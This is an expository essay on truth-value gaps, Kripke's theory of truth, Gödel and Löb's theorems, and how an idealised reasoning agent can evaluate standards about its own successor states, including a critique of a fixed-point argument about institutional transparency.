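# Truth-value gaps and partial predicates for agents that judge their own future conduct

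## How can an agent's standard come to apply to itself, and what goes wrong?

A sentence has a truth-value gap when it is neither true nor false. Aristotle suggested that some statements about the future have such gaps, and since the late 1960s logicians have used gaps to address the paradoxes that arise when a language contains a word for the truth of its own sentences. The corresponding notion for predicates is a partial predicate, which has an extension (the things it is true of) and an anti-extension (the things it is false of), and some things may be in neither.

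An agent that judges its own future conduct has a standard, meaning a condition that it requires its present and future states to meet. It asks whether its successors, which may be later states or rewritten versions of itself, will meet that standard. The agent here is idealised and derives its conclusions from axioms by fixed rules. Logical trouble starts when the standard concerns verdicts, as in "every conclusion my successor acts on is true" or "the next state is acceptable by this same standard", because "true" and "acceptable" then apply to sentences that contain those very words. A standard about the outside world, such as "the reactor stays below 400 degrees", causes no such trouble.

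An agent could do without the word "true" if it only wanted to endorse its successor's conclusions one at a time. But a successor might draw infinitely many conclusions, and no finite list covers them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) reports that many philosophers now think the word is for making general endorsements. Someone who accepts a theory can express agreement with all its consequences at once by asserting that everything that follows from it is true. An agent needs this kind of sentence to vouch for its future reasoning.

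### How a formula comes to refer to itself

A formal system consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, all explicit enough for a machine to check whether a series of lines is a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms govern addition, multiplication and induction on the whole numbers. Its sentences are about numbers, and it has no word for "sentence" or "proof".

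Kurt Gödel solved this problem in 1931 by coding formulas as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes a version in which each symbol gets a number and any finite sequence of numbers can be coded as a single number. Every formula and every proof therefore has a code number, and converting between a formula and its code is mechanical. Logicians write ⌜A⌝ for the code of A. Operations on formulas then correspond to operations on numbers. For example, an arithmetical function takes ⌜A⌝ to ⌜not A⌝. Similarly, an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) holds exactly when x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y, so "There is an x such that Prf(x, y)" expresses that the formula with code y is provable. An agent that knows arithmetic can therefore reason about its own reasoning without a special faculty of introspection.

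The next step is the diagonal lemma. Take any formula A(x) with one free variable, that is, one blank for a number to fill. The lemma states that there is a sentence D for which the system proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where "↔" means "if and only if". Bolander (2006), in *An introduction to Bolander, Hendricks, Pedersen (eds.): Self-Reference*, describes the trick behind it as applying a formula to its own code. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* runs, in words, as follows.

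1. Filling a blank is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can express it: from the code of a formula and a number n, one can calculate the code of the same formula with n in the blank.
2. Let B(x) be the formula "filling the blank of formula number x with x itself gives a formula whose code has property A".
3. B(x) has a code of its own. Call it k, and let D be B(k).
4. Written out, D is "filling the blank of formula number k with k gives a formula whose code has property A". But formula number k is B(x), and filling its blank with k gives B(k), which is D. So D holds exactly when ⌜D⌝ has property A, and the system can prove this because it can do the calculation.

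The lemma guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) provably have the same truth value, which is enough for the paradoxes. Logicians often say that D "says of itself" that it has property A, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this phrase suggests too much, because the two sentences need not have the same meaning.

In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), the paper that started the modern theory of truth-value gaps, Saul Kripke argued that no test of form or meaning can identify paradoxical sentences in advance, so a designer cannot forbid them that way. According to Kripke, Gödel's coding makes self-referential sentences as legitimate as arithmetic, and ordinary remarks can be paradoxical too. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's claims about Watergate are false, while Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. If Nixon's other claims are evenly split between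 true and false, and Jones has said nothing else about Watergate, each remark is true if and only if it is false. The wording gives no warning of this, because the paradox depends on what else the two men have said and whether it is true. An agent that vets the wording of its standards before adopting them has the same problem, because the outcome depends partly on what its successors will assert.

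### The T-scheme and the liar

What should "true" mean for such an agent? The logician Alfred Tarski proposed a minimum in the 1930s. For every sentence A,

True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A.

According to the T-scheme, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. Its two halves are capture, which leads from A to "A is true", and release, which leads from "A is true" to A. Truth obeys both, but other notions obey only one. Knowledge, for example, obeys release, since whatever someone knows is so, but not capture, since many facts are unknown.

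Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "x is not true" gives the liar, a sentence L such that L and "L is not true" imply each other. The following short derivation of the contradiction is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

1. Either L is true or L is not true. (Excluded middle: "A or not A" holds for every A.)
2. Suppose that L is true.
3. Then L. (Release, from 2.)
4. Then L is not true. (From 3, by the construction of L.) This contradicts 2.
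5. Suppose instead that L is not true.
6. Then L. (From 5, by the construction of L.)
7. Then L is true. (Capture, from 6.) This contradicts 5.
8. So L is both true and not true. (Both halves of line 1 lead here.)
9. So B, for any sentence B at all. (Explosion: a contradiction implies everything.)

Line 9 makes the agent's proofs uninformative, because B can be any sentence. If B is "state 1 is harmless", the agent can prove it, but it can prove "state 1 is harmful" equally well. Anyone who wants to keep capture and release for all sentences has to change the logic instead. In a paracomplete logic, line 1 does not hold for every sentence, and in a paraconsistent logic, line 9 does not follow from the earlier lines.

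Calling L neither true nor false does not obviously resolve its paradox. A sentence in the gap is, on the face of it, not true, and "L is not true" is equivalent to L. The gap does work against a simpler liar, "this sentence is false", whose paradox depends on the assumption that every sentence is either true or false. Dropping excluded middle alone does not suffice for L either, because a second derivation does not use it. Suppose L is true. Then L follows by release, so L is not true, which contradicts the supposition. Hence L is not true, and this conclusion no longer depends on the supposition. But the conclusion is L itself, so by capture L is true. A logician who drops line 1 must therefore also restrict this kind of proof by contradiction.

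The paradox can also arise across several speakers, and similarly between an agent and its successor. Suppose the agent's verdict in state 0 is "what state 1 concludes is true", and its successor's conclusion in state 1 is "the verdict of state 0 is not true". Neither statement refers to itself, but the first is true if and only if the second is, and the second is true if and only if the first is not.

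Tarski used the liar paradox to prove that if a consistent formal system contains enough arithmetic, no formula of its language satisfies the T-scheme for all sentences of that language. Gödel had reached a version of this result by 1930, before Tarski published his. In the proof, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence L such that L ↔ not True(⌜L⌝), and the T-scheme gives L ↔ True(⌜L⌝), which is a contradiction. The theorem concerns formulas that can be built from the system's existing vocabulary. Halbach and Rossi (2024), in *Syntax, Truth, Paradox*, point out that one may still add "true" as a new word with its own axioms, though these cannot include the whole T-scheme if the logic is classical.

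Halbach and Rossi also warn that repairing the axioms and proving the new theory consistent does not show that the paradox is gone. The theory may still be omega-inconsistent, which means that it proves each numerical instance of a claim and also proves that some instance fails. An agent with such a theory could prove that state 0 is harmless, that state 1 is harmless, and so on for every number, and also prove that some state is harmful. Nobody should let such an agent plan, even though it would never derive an outright contradiction.

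### The truth-teller

The truth-teller, "this sentence is true", is the liar without the "not". It is not paradoxical, because we can call it either true or false without contradiction. But nothing determines which it is. Kripke writes that such sentences "yield no determinate truth conditions".

Kripke diagnosed both sentences by asking how anyone would find out their truth value. To evaluate "what the newspaper printed is true", one looks at what it printed. If that also mentions truth, one looks further. The original sentence is grounded if the search ends in sentences that do not mention truth, such as "snow is white". For the truth-teller, the search goes in a circle. The search can also go on forever without a circle, as in Kripke's infinite sequence of sentences in which each one is "the next sentence is true". The truth-teller, the liar and every sentence in this sequence are ungrounded.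 Kripke's theory enlarges the extension and anti-extension of "true" step by step, and it gives ungrounded sentences like these no value.

### Provability is a different predicate

An agent that works by proof can ask whether its verdicts are provable instead of whether they are true, but these are different questions. Provability is definable in arithmetic, so if the provable sentences were exactly the true ones, the formula for provability would also define truth. Tarski's theorem shows that no arithmetic formula can do that.

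Let F be a consistent system with enough arithmetic. Replacing "true" with "provable in F" in the liar gives the Gödel sentence G, which F proves equivalent to "G is not provable in F". Suppose F proved G. F can check proofs, so it would also prove "G is provable in F", and hence not-G, which would make it inconsistent. So F does not prove G. Unlike the liar, this leads to no contradiction, only to a limit on what F can prove. G is unprovable and, with the usual definition of provability, true.

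Gödel's second theorem limits self-trust, because it implies that F cannot prove its own consistency. The argument in the last paragraph is elementary enough for F to carry out, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G is not provable in F", which amounts to "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that F is consistent, it would prove G, and it cannot. Other systems may still prove that F is consistent, and people may have good reasons to believe it. The theorem also depends on using an ordinary definition of "provable". The logician J. Barkley Rosser devised a substitute that counts a sentence as provable only if it has a proof and no proof of its negation comes earlier in the ordering of codes. F can prove that it is consistent in Rosser's sense, but an agent that did this would owe the result to the definition and would gain no reason to trust itself.

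An agent wants more than consistency. It also wants to know that its proofs are sound, meaning that they prove only true sentences. F cannot define truth for its own language, so the agent has to express this with the soundness scheme "if A is provable in F, then A", for every sentence A. This is release with provability in place of truth. Löb's theorem (1955) shows that F proves an instance of this scheme only when F already proves A.

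Gödel's second theorem implies that a consistent system F can prove "if A is provable in F, then A" only when it also proves A. If F proves this conditional, then adding not-A to F as an axiom gives a system that proves A is not provable in F. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding not-A to F produces a contradiction only if F proves A. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so F and not-A contradict each other, which means that F proves A. An agent therefore cannot have the instances of the scheme it would find useful, those for conclusions it has not yet reached. This produces the Löbian obstacle, the inability of a proof-based agent to trust a successor that uses the same system.

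Löb's theorem also settles the provability counterpart of the truth-teller, "this sentence is true", which has no determinate value. Let H be a sentence that F proves equivalent to "H is provable in F". Then F proves "if H is provable in F, then H", so by the theorem F proves H. "This sentence is provable" is therefore both provable and true, given the usual definition of provability. An agent that confuses "true" with "provable" will get the wrong answer here.

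### An agent with a succession of states

Consider an agent that passes through states 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, and three things that it might want to judge.

(a) The agent wants every state to be harmless and to hand over only to a state that meets the same standard. So it stipulates:

Acceptable(n) ↔ state n is harmless and True(⌜Acceptable(n+1)⌝).

(b) The agent has a duty to press a button, and any state may leave the task to the next:

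Kept(n) ↔ the agent presses the button in state n or True(⌜Kept(n+1)⌝).

(c) The agent makes a single commitment whose content is that this very commitment will not be kept.

Each of the first two definitions uses the word it defines. This is legitimate because the diagonal lemma has a version with a free variable, which Halbach and Rossi state and prove. That version yields a formula with a blank for n that is equivalent, for every n, to a chosen condition on n and the formula's own code. The agent can calculate the code of "Acceptable(n+1)" from the formula's code, so the definition works.

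Of the three, (c) resembles the liar. A commitment is kept, in the ordinary sense, if its content turns out true, so the content of (c) is equivalent to its own untruth. With capture and release, the nine lines above apply to it word for word.

Cases (a) and (b) contain no "not", and they are relatives of the truth-teller. Suppose every state is harmless. Then "Acceptable(n)" is equivalent to "'Acceptable(n+1)' is true", and the sentences form Kripke's infinite sequence. We can count them all as true or all as false without contradiction. The same happens to "Kept(n)" if the agent never presses the button. Most people would like to call the endlessly harmless agent acceptable but would hesitate to call the endlessly postponed duty kept. The T-scheme gives no ground for treating the two cases differently.

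(a) and (b) avoid contradiction because each verdict refers to only finitely many later ones, not because there is no circle. The philosopher Stephen Yablo found an infinite sequence of sentences that is paradoxical even though each sentence refers only to later ones. Suppose each state n of the agent issues the verdict "no verdict of any later state is true". If the verdict of some state n is true, then all later verdicts are untrue. But if the verdict of state n+1 is untrue, some verdict after it must be true, which contradicts the verdict of state n. So no verdict is true, but that makes the verdict of state 0 true, which is a contradiction. Each of Yablo's sentences refers to infinitely many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) explains that a sequence in which each sentence refers to only finitely many later ones always has a consistent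 assignment of truth values. (a) and (b) are of this kind because they refer just one step ahead, but nothing in their definitions makes the consistent assignment the only one.

### Three reasons for having no verdict

An agent may find no verdict on "Acceptable(0)" for reasons unrelated to paradox. The simplest is ignorance, since state 12 might run a program whose effects the agent has not worked out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives a comparable example from the past, in which nobody is in a position to assert that a mosquito annoyed Caesar as he crossed the Rubicon. Either one did or none did, and only the evidence is missing.

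A sentence may also lack a truth value because the future is still open. Aristotle's example in *De Interpretatione* is a sea battle. If "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true today, he reasoned, the battle is necessary; if it is already false, the battle is impossible. Since the battle is neither, the sentence is not yet true or false. This differs from ignorance because, on Aristotle's view, there is not yet any fact to know. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz built the first three-valued logic on this idea, giving such sentences a third value, "indeterminate". He wanted to escape fatalism and believed that Aristotle had found the same solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Future Contingents*.

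Łukasiewicz's logic has a drawback that matters to a planner. A disjunction of two indeterminate sentences is itself indeterminate, so "either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there will not" is not true, although Aristotle called it necessary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this against Łukasiewicz, and adds that if all statements about contingent events are indeterminate, it becomes hard to explain why anyone may assert that the sun will rise. Supervaluationism, a rival approach, counts a sentence as true if it is true in every possible future. The disjunction is then true although neither half is, so supervaluationism keeps the law of excluded middle while giving up bivalence, the principle that every sentence is true or false.

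The remaining reason is that the sentence has no truth value at all, now or later. In Bolander's summary, the computer scientist Don Perlis holds that the world normally comes first, then the sentence, then its meaning, and only then its truth or falsity. To evaluate "L is true", one would have to look at the world to see whether L holds, but that depends on whether "L is true" is itself true, so the evaluation never starts. Kripke insisted that "undefined" in his theory is not an extra truth value alongside true and false, which separates his gaps from Łukasiewicz's third value even where the two use similar tables.

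An agent that is ignorant should investigate, and one that faces an open future should wait or choose a plan that works either way. Neither response helps with a sentence that lacks a truth value. Even after the deadline for commitment (c) has passed and every relevant event is on record, the question whether the agent kept it has no consistent classical answer. Commitment (c) therefore differs from the sea battle, although both are about the future. Similarly, in (a), even if the agent has a proof that all its states will be harmless and its program determines its whole future, so that nothing is unknown or open, its only ground for calling state 0 acceptable is the acceptability of state 1.

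## How does leaving some claims without a truth value avoid contradiction?

By Tarski's theorem, no classical predicate can obey the T-scheme for every sentence of its own language, so Kripke used a partial one. He imagines explaining the word "true" to someone who does not yet know it. He tells the learner to assert that a sentence is true exactly when they would assert the sentence, and to deny that it is true exactly when they would deny the sentence. At first the learner can apply this only to sentences that do not mention truth, such as "snow is white". Once they assert that sentence, they can assert "'Snow is white' is true". If a newspaper printed "snow is white", they can then assert "something in this newspaper is true", and then that this last sentence is true. They never reach a verdict on the liar L, because they would already need a verdict on L to do so.

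Kripke's construction makes this process exact with rules for evaluating a sentence when some of its parts have no truth value, and a procedure for enlarging the extension and anti-extension of "true".

### Rules for sentences with gaps

Kripke mainly uses the rules of strong Kleene logic, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. "Not A" is false if A is true, true if A is false, and has no value if A has none. For "and" and "or", the order of the two parts makes no difference:

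| One part | Other part | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| true | no value | no value | true |
| false | false | false | false |
| false | no value | false | no value |
| no value | no value | no value | no value |

"Every n is F" works like an endless "and". It is true if F(n) is true for every n, false if F(n) is false for at least one n, and otherwise has no value. "Some n is F" works like an endless "or". It is true if F(n) is true for at least one n, false if F(n) is false for every n, and otherwise has no value. "If A, then B" is short for "not A, or B".

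A sentence can therefore have a truth value even when one of its parts lacks one. For example, "Snow is white or L" is true whether L is true, false or neither. Kleene also defined "weak" tables, in which a compound sentence lacks a value whenever any of its parts does.

The strong rules consider only the values of the parts, not how the parts are related, so "L or not L" has no value. *Supervaluations, truth, and intutionistic logic* (Dopico, 2025) points out that even "if L, then L" has none. Supervaluation, which considers every way of filling the gaps, is meant to make such sentences true again.

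### Building up the extension of "true"

An interpretation of "true" is a pair of sets with no member in common, its extension and its anti-extension, and "A is true" has no value if A is in neither. Given such a pair, the Kleene rules assign every sentence of the language at most one value. The sentences that come out true form a new extension, and those that come out false, together with any numbers that do not code a sentence, form a new anti-extension. Kripke repeats this step.

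1. At stage 0, both sets are empty. Sentences that do not mention truth get their ordinary values. So do some that do mention it, such as "snow is white or L".
2. Each later stage uses the verdicts of the stage before it to interpret "true". "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true at stage 1, the sentence that calls *that* sentence true becomes true at stage 2, and so on.
3. After all the finite stages comes stage ω, which pools their verdicts. Stages ω+1, ω+2 and so on follow, with another pooling whenever an endless run of stages is complete. Logicians call these stage numbers ordinals.

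Some claims can't be settled before stage ω. One example is the claim that every sentence in the sequence "snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true" and so on is true. No finite stage settles this, because at each one only part of the sequence has truth values. Stage ω can settle it because by then every sentence in the sequence has one.

The construction works because the step is monotone, meaning that if one interpretation of "true" extends another by filling some of its gaps, every sentence that already had a value keeps it. For example, an "or" sentence is true if at least one part is true and false if both parts are false, and those parts keep their values when gaps elsewhere are filled. The same holds for "not", "and" and the quantifiers, because no rule gives a sentence a value on the basis that something lacks one.

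Each stage therefore keeps all the verdicts of earlier stages. Stage 1 extends stage 0 because stage 0 has no verdicts. If one stage extends the stage before it, monotonicity ensures that the next stage extends it in turn. Pooling verdicts doesn't remove any. Each stage before the last settles at least one new sentence, so the process must stop when there are no more sentences it can settle. The resulting interpretation is a fixed point because another step gives the same pair.

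This is also the least fixed point, which means that every other fixed point contains all its verdicts. To see why, take any fixed point P. P extends the empty interpretation. If P extends the interpretation at some stage, then by monotonicity, applying the step to P gives an interpretation that extends the next stage. Since applying the step to P gives P again, P itself extends the next stage, and by the same reasoning every stage after it.

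At a fixed point, "A is true" and A either have the same value or both have none. An agent may therefore use capture and release as rules of inference for every sentence, including L. The nine-line derivation of a contradiction from L fails at its first line, because "L is true or L is not true" has no value. The derivation that avoided excluded middle fails at its proof by contradiction, because a sentence with no value can lead to its own negation without being false.

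*Minimising disquotational truth* (Brocci and Leigh, 2026) describes another way to get a monotone step while keeping classical logic. This method admits a sentence to the extension only if "true" is within the scope of an even number of negations, including zero. The definitions of Acceptable and Kept meet this condition, but L does not.

### Grounded and paradoxical sentences

Kripke made the informal idea of groundedness precise by defining a sentence as grounded if it has a truth value in the least fixed point. A sentence is paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point. L is paradoxical because giving it either truth value in a fixed point would bring back the liar contradiction. Many sentences are neither grounded nor paradoxical.

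| Sentence | In the least fixed point | In other fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| "'Snow is white' is true" | true | true in all |
| "This sentence is true" | no value | true in some, false in some |
| "Either this sentence or its negation is true" | no value | true in some, false in none |
| "This sentence is not true" | no value | no value in any |

The construction reaches a fixed point in which the truth-teller is true if it starts with the truth-teller already in the extension. The step keeps it there, and the stages grow as before. Starting with the truth-teller in the anti-extension makes it false instead. *On the Weak Kleene Scheme in Kripke's Theory of Truth* (Cain and Damnjanovic, 1991) explains that there are as many fixed points as real numbers, since a language with arithmetic contains infinitely many independent truth-tellers.

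Kripke made no firm recommendation about which fixed point to use, though he thought the least one was probably the most natural model of the ordinary concept of truth. He also pointed to another candidate, the largest intrinsic fixed point. A fixed point is intrinsic if no truth value it assigns conflicts with one assigned by any other fixed point. The largest of these settles as much as possible without arbitrary choices. It makes the third sentence in the table true but leaves the truth-teller without a truth value.

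Circular-looking sentences can still be grounded if the facts are favourable. In another of Kripke's Watergate examples, Dean says that all of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Suppose Dean has also said something true about Watergate. Then Nixon's remark is false, whatever the status of Dean's remark about Nixon. If all Nixon's other statements about Watergate are false too, Dean's remark is true. Similarly, two states of an agent may condemn all of each other's conclusions, and both judgements can still receive a definite verdict if the states' other conclusions settle the matter.

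### The agent's verdicts, stage by stage

The following example applies Kripke's rules to the agent with states 0, 1, 2 and so on. As before, "Acceptable(n)" requires state n to be harmless and "Acceptable(n+1)" to be true, while "Kept(n)" requires either the agent to press the button in state n or "Kept(n+1)" to be true. We assume that every claim of the form "state n is harmless" or "the agent presses the button in state n" is either true or false.

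Suppose first that state 3 is harmful and all the others are harmless. "Acceptable(3)" is an "and" sentence with a false part, so it is false at stage 0, although its other part has no value. At stage 1, "'Acceptable(3)' is true" is false, which makes "Acceptable(2)" false. The verdict moves back one state per stage. A single press in state 3 has the mirror-image effect on Kept:

| Stage | New verdict if only state 3 is harmful | New verdict if the agent presses only in state 3 |
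|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acceptable(3) is false | Kept(3) is true |
| 1 | Acceptable(2) is false | Kept(2) is true |
| 2 | Acceptable(1) is false | Kept(1) is true |
| 3 | Acceptable(0) is false | Kept(0) is true |
| later | none | none |

This depends on the strong tables. Under the weak ones, "Acceptable(3)" would have no value because its second part has none, and no later stage would give it one. An agent with an endless future would never find any of its states unacceptable, however harmful.

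Now suppose that every state is harmless. At stage 0, "Acceptable(n)" joins a true part with a part that has no value, so it has no value either. The same calculation shows that if no "Acceptable" sentence has a value at one stage, none gets a value at the next. Pooling stages where none has a value doesn't give any of them one, so they still have no value at stage ω or any later stage. The agent therefore never counts as acceptable by its own standard, even though it is harmless in every state.

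If the agent never presses the button, the Kept sentences stay in the gap too. "Kept(n)" now joins a false part and a part without a value by "or", and it could become false only if "Kept(n+1)" were false first. The standard therefore never registers the failure. An agent that tests its plans by asking whether they make "Kept(0)" false will find nothing wrong with postponing for ever. (Proof-based agents can also postpone endlessly, by reasoning about what their successors will prove.)

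Changing to another fixed point does not give a principled answer. If all states are harmless, "Acceptable(n)" has the same status as "Acceptable(n+1)" in every fixed point, so either every sentence in the sequence is true, every one is false, or every one lacks a truth value. The same holds for Kept if no press comes. A designer could choose a fixed point that makes every Acceptable sentence true and every Kept sentence false, as most people would want, but that choice would rest on a view about safety and duties, not on the meaning of "true". The largest intrinsic fixed point leaves both sequences without truth values.

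The gaps arise because each state's verdict depends on its successor's verdict, without end, and not because any facts are missing. "Every state is harmless" mentions only states, so it is true at stage 0 if they are all harmless. "The agent presses the button in some state" is likewise false at stage 0 if the agent never presses it. A designer who states the two standards in this form gets the verdicts that most people expect. Using the word "true" does not by itself create a gap, because "for every n, 'state n is harmless' is true" gets its value at stage 1.

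A last state would also remove the gaps. For example, an agent might have exactly 1,000 states, with the last one, state 999, acceptable if and only if it is harmless. Then "Acceptable(999)" gets its value at stage 0, and "Acceptable(0)" gets its value by stage 999.

The commitment that this very commitment will not be kept has no truth value in any fixed point, and neither do the sentences in Yablo's sequence, so choosing a different fixed point does not help.

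### No agent can compute the least fixed point

No program can list all the sentences that are true in the least fixed point, so an agent has no such list to consult. Stage 0 alone contains all truths of arithmetic, which no program can enumerate, and the truth predicate makes the problem much harder still.

Kripke found that over arithmetic the construction stops at the first nonrecursive ordinal, which is the first ordinal too long for any program to lay out as an ordering of whole numbers. Meadows later gave a direct proof in *Infinitary Tableau for Semantic Truth*. According to Speranski's *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke's theory of truth* (2017), John Burgess showed in 1986 that the resulting set of truths is Π¹₁-complete. A set of numbers is Π¹₁ if a condition of the form "for every set X of whole numbers, ..." defines it, where the rest of the condition quantifies only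 over individual numbers. It is Π¹₁-complete if a program can also translate membership questions about any other Π¹₁ set into questions about this one. Even a device that answered every question of arithmetic would not be enough to compute a Π¹₁-complete set.

In the running example, the complexity arises if states can have more than one successor. Suppose a program generates a tree of harmless states, where a state may have infinitely many possible successors and is acceptable only if all of them are. States without successors are acceptable at stage 0. Any other state gets the verdict "acceptable" exactly when no chain of successors from it is endless. Whether a tree generated by a program is free of endless chains is a standard example of a Π¹₁-complete question. Cain and Damnjanovic prove a related lemma for the weak tables with a special coding of sentences. In it, chains of truth claims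 are grounded only if they end, although some fixed point makes all of the claims true.

Branching also makes the transfinite stages unavoidable. Suppose a state has infinitely many successors. The first starts a chain of one state, the second a chain of two, and so on. Every chain ends, but at every finite stage some successors still have no verdict, so the original state becomes acceptable only at stage ω.

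Other ways of interpreting "true" have the same problem. According to Kremer's summary of Burgess's survey, the complexity of many of them ranges from the Π¹₁ level, or its counterpart Σ¹₁, to the next level up. Horsten and Leigh (2017), in *Truth is Simple*, accept that the set of truths is complicated but reply that the principles governing truth can still be simple. These principles are the useful part of the theory for an agent, because it can reason from axioms that hold of the set even though it cannot compute the set.

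Those axioms will not fully describe this set of truths because, as Speranski notes, no set of axioms that a program can list is satisfied by this set alone. For example, Brocci and Leigh point out that the T-scheme restricted to sentences in which "true" stands under an even number of "nots" holds in every fixed point of the monotone step they describe, not only the least. An endlessly harmless agent is acceptable in some of these fixed points but not in others, so an agent that reasons from this scheme can neither prove nor refute "Acceptable(0)". Brocci and Leigh's own theory permits certain circular proofs in order to describe the least fixed point more closely.

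### An attempted application to institutional transparency

In *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, Alpay and Alakkad (2025) apply partial predicates to institutions that must disclose facts about themselves, including facts about their own disclosures. They introduce a predicate for "this statement is transparently disclosed and true". The diagonal lemma yields a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not itself transparent. They argue that no such predicate can be both sound and defined for every sentence, and propose leaving problematic cases undetermined, as Kripke did. An institution could disclose ordinary facts in full and leave open whether that disclosure is itself transparent.

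The idea is reasonable, but the operator they write down does not support it. For a set X of accepted sentences, they define

F(X) = {True(⌜A⌝) : A is in X} ∪ {not True(⌜A⌝) : A is not in X}.

F is not monotone, because adding a sentence to X can remove one from F(X). For example, F(X) contains "'Snow is white' is not true" when X is empty, but not when X contains "Snow is white". The Knaster–Tarski theorem, which guarantees a least fixed point for monotone operators on suitable orderings, therefore does not apply to F. Alpay and Alakkad describe the process as monotone and infer from the theorem that it has a least fixed point.

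The failure is worse for the liar sentence L, which is "L is not true". L is in F(X) exactly when L is not in X, so F has no fixed point, meaning no set X satisfies X = F(X). Applying F repeatedly adds L and removes it at alternate steps.

Kripke's rule, by contrast, accepts "A is not true" only when it has already accepted "not A". The absence of A is not enough. Alpay and Alakkad add that strong Kleene logic should keep undecided sentences undecided, which would give Kripke's construction if they changed the formula to match. Their later version uses separate sets of sentences labelled true and false, but it allows the transparency claim for an unsettled sentence to be either undetermined "or possibly false". Only the first option is monotone. Alpay and Alakkad attribute the second to Kripke's minimal fixed point, but his construction leaves such claims undefined. They also say that every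 truth in the least fixed point appears at a finite stage. This is wrong for a language with arithmetic, and the state with ever longer chains of successors is a counterexample.

The proposal to leave paradoxical transparency claims undetermined is consistent when Kripke's operator replaces F. The recommendation to disclose only the minimum required by the least fixed point assumes a monotone disclosure policy and a risk that never falls as disclosure grows. Even then, the least fixed point may reveal too little to meet the required standard of accountability.

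The same mistake would be easy to make in an agent, because treating every unsettled claim as untrue looks cautious. Suppose the agent will press the button in state 3 and applies this rule from the start. At stage 0 it concludes that "Kept(0)" is false, and at stage 3 it has to reverse that verdict, so any action it based on the first verdict was based on an error. If the agent never presses the button, the rule gives the verdict most people want, that the duty is not kept, but it also makes every state of an endlessly harmless agent count as unacceptable.

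## How much reasoning does a partial truth predicate leave the agent?

An agent cannot compute the least fixed point, so it has to reason about truth from axioms. Logicians have turned Kripke's theory into axioms in two main ways. Kripke–Feferman (KF), from a 1991 paper by Solomon Feferman, describes the partial predicate in classical logic. Partial Kripke–Feferman (PKF), which Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten introduced in 2006, gives up classical logic for sentences that contain "true".

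According to Halbach and Nicolai, in *On the costs of nonclassical logic*, both theories capture the same conception of truth. Over the ordinary whole numbers, each holds in exactly the fixed points of Kripke's construction, if one also admits those with gluts. But the two theories allow very different amounts of reasoning.

### KF: classical reasoning about a partial predicate

KF adds axioms to Peano arithmetic that restate the Kleene rules as claims about truth. For all sentences A and B:

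- "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true.
- "Not (A and B)" is true if and only if "not A" is true or "not B" is true.
- "Not not A" is true if and only if A is true.
- "Every n is F" is true if and only if F(n) is true for every n, and "not every n is F" is true if and only if "not F(n)" is true for some n.
- "A is true" is true if and only if A is true, and "A is not true" is true if and only if "not A" is true.

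"Or" and "some" have matching axioms, and induction applies to all sentences, including those that contain "true". KF has no axiom that "not A" is true if and only if A is not true, since that would bring back the liar contradiction. One direction is safe, and many versions of KF include it as a consistency axiom: if "not A" is true, then A is not true.

With the consistency axiom, KF proves release, "if A is true, then A", for every sentence A. The proof is by induction on the structure of A and needs the new axiom for sentences of the form "B is not true". If such a sentence is true, then "not B" is true, so by consistency B is not true. With release, the liar derivation that does without excluded middle works up to its last step. If the liar sentence L were true, release would give L, which means that L is not true. So L is not true, and because this conclusion is L itself, the theory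 has the odd feature of proving a sentence that it also proves is not true.

KF therefore proves L and also proves that L is not true. Capture would turn this into a contradiction, but KF does not have capture for every sentence. If the consistency axiom is replaced with the axiom that, for every sentence A, at least one of A and "not A" is true, KF instead proves not L and also proves that L is true. Castaldo and Stern (2020) point out in *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program* that with neither axiom, KF still proves that one of these two odd combinations holds.

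The agent's commitment (c) is that (c) will not be kept. An agent that reasons in KF with the consistency axiom proves both that it will not keep (c) and that this conclusion is not true. If its standard is to assert only truths, it can prove that it violates that standard.

### PKF: reasoning inside the partial logic

PKF states most of its principles as inferences. From "'A and B' is true" an agent may infer "A is true and B is true", and the reverse. PKF also has a rule that KF must leave out, which lets the agent infer "'not A' is true" from "A is not true", and the reverse. This rule is harmless because both derivations of the liar contradiction fail in PKF's logic.

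PKF proves A exactly when it proves "A is true", so an agent that uses PKF never proves both A and "A is not true". PKF is fully classical for sentences without "true", but for other sentences it doesn't prove even every instance of "if A, then A". For example, it doesn't prove "if L, then L".

This affects ordinary planning. Suppose every state of the agent is harmless. The agent can infer "Acceptable(0)" from "Acceptable(1)", but it cannot prove the sentence "if Acceptable(1), then Acceptable(0)". PKF proves only sentences that are true in every fixed point, and this conditional has no truth value in the least fixed point because neither of its parts has one. Feferman complained in 1984 that in such logics "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on".

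### Measuring the loss

Logicians measure how much a theory can prove by its proof-theoretic strength. Roughly, a theory is stronger if it can justify reasoning along longer countdowns. For example, suppose every state of an agent carries three counters. Each successor must lower one counter and may then reset the counters after it to any numbers. The first counter can fall only finitely often, the second can fall only finitely often between two drops of the first, and so on, so every chain of successors ends.

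Ordinals measure the length of such countdowns. Three counters correspond to ω^3, and k counters to ω^k. If the number of counters can also be chosen at the first state, the countdown has length ω^ω. ε0 is the first ordinal beyond all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

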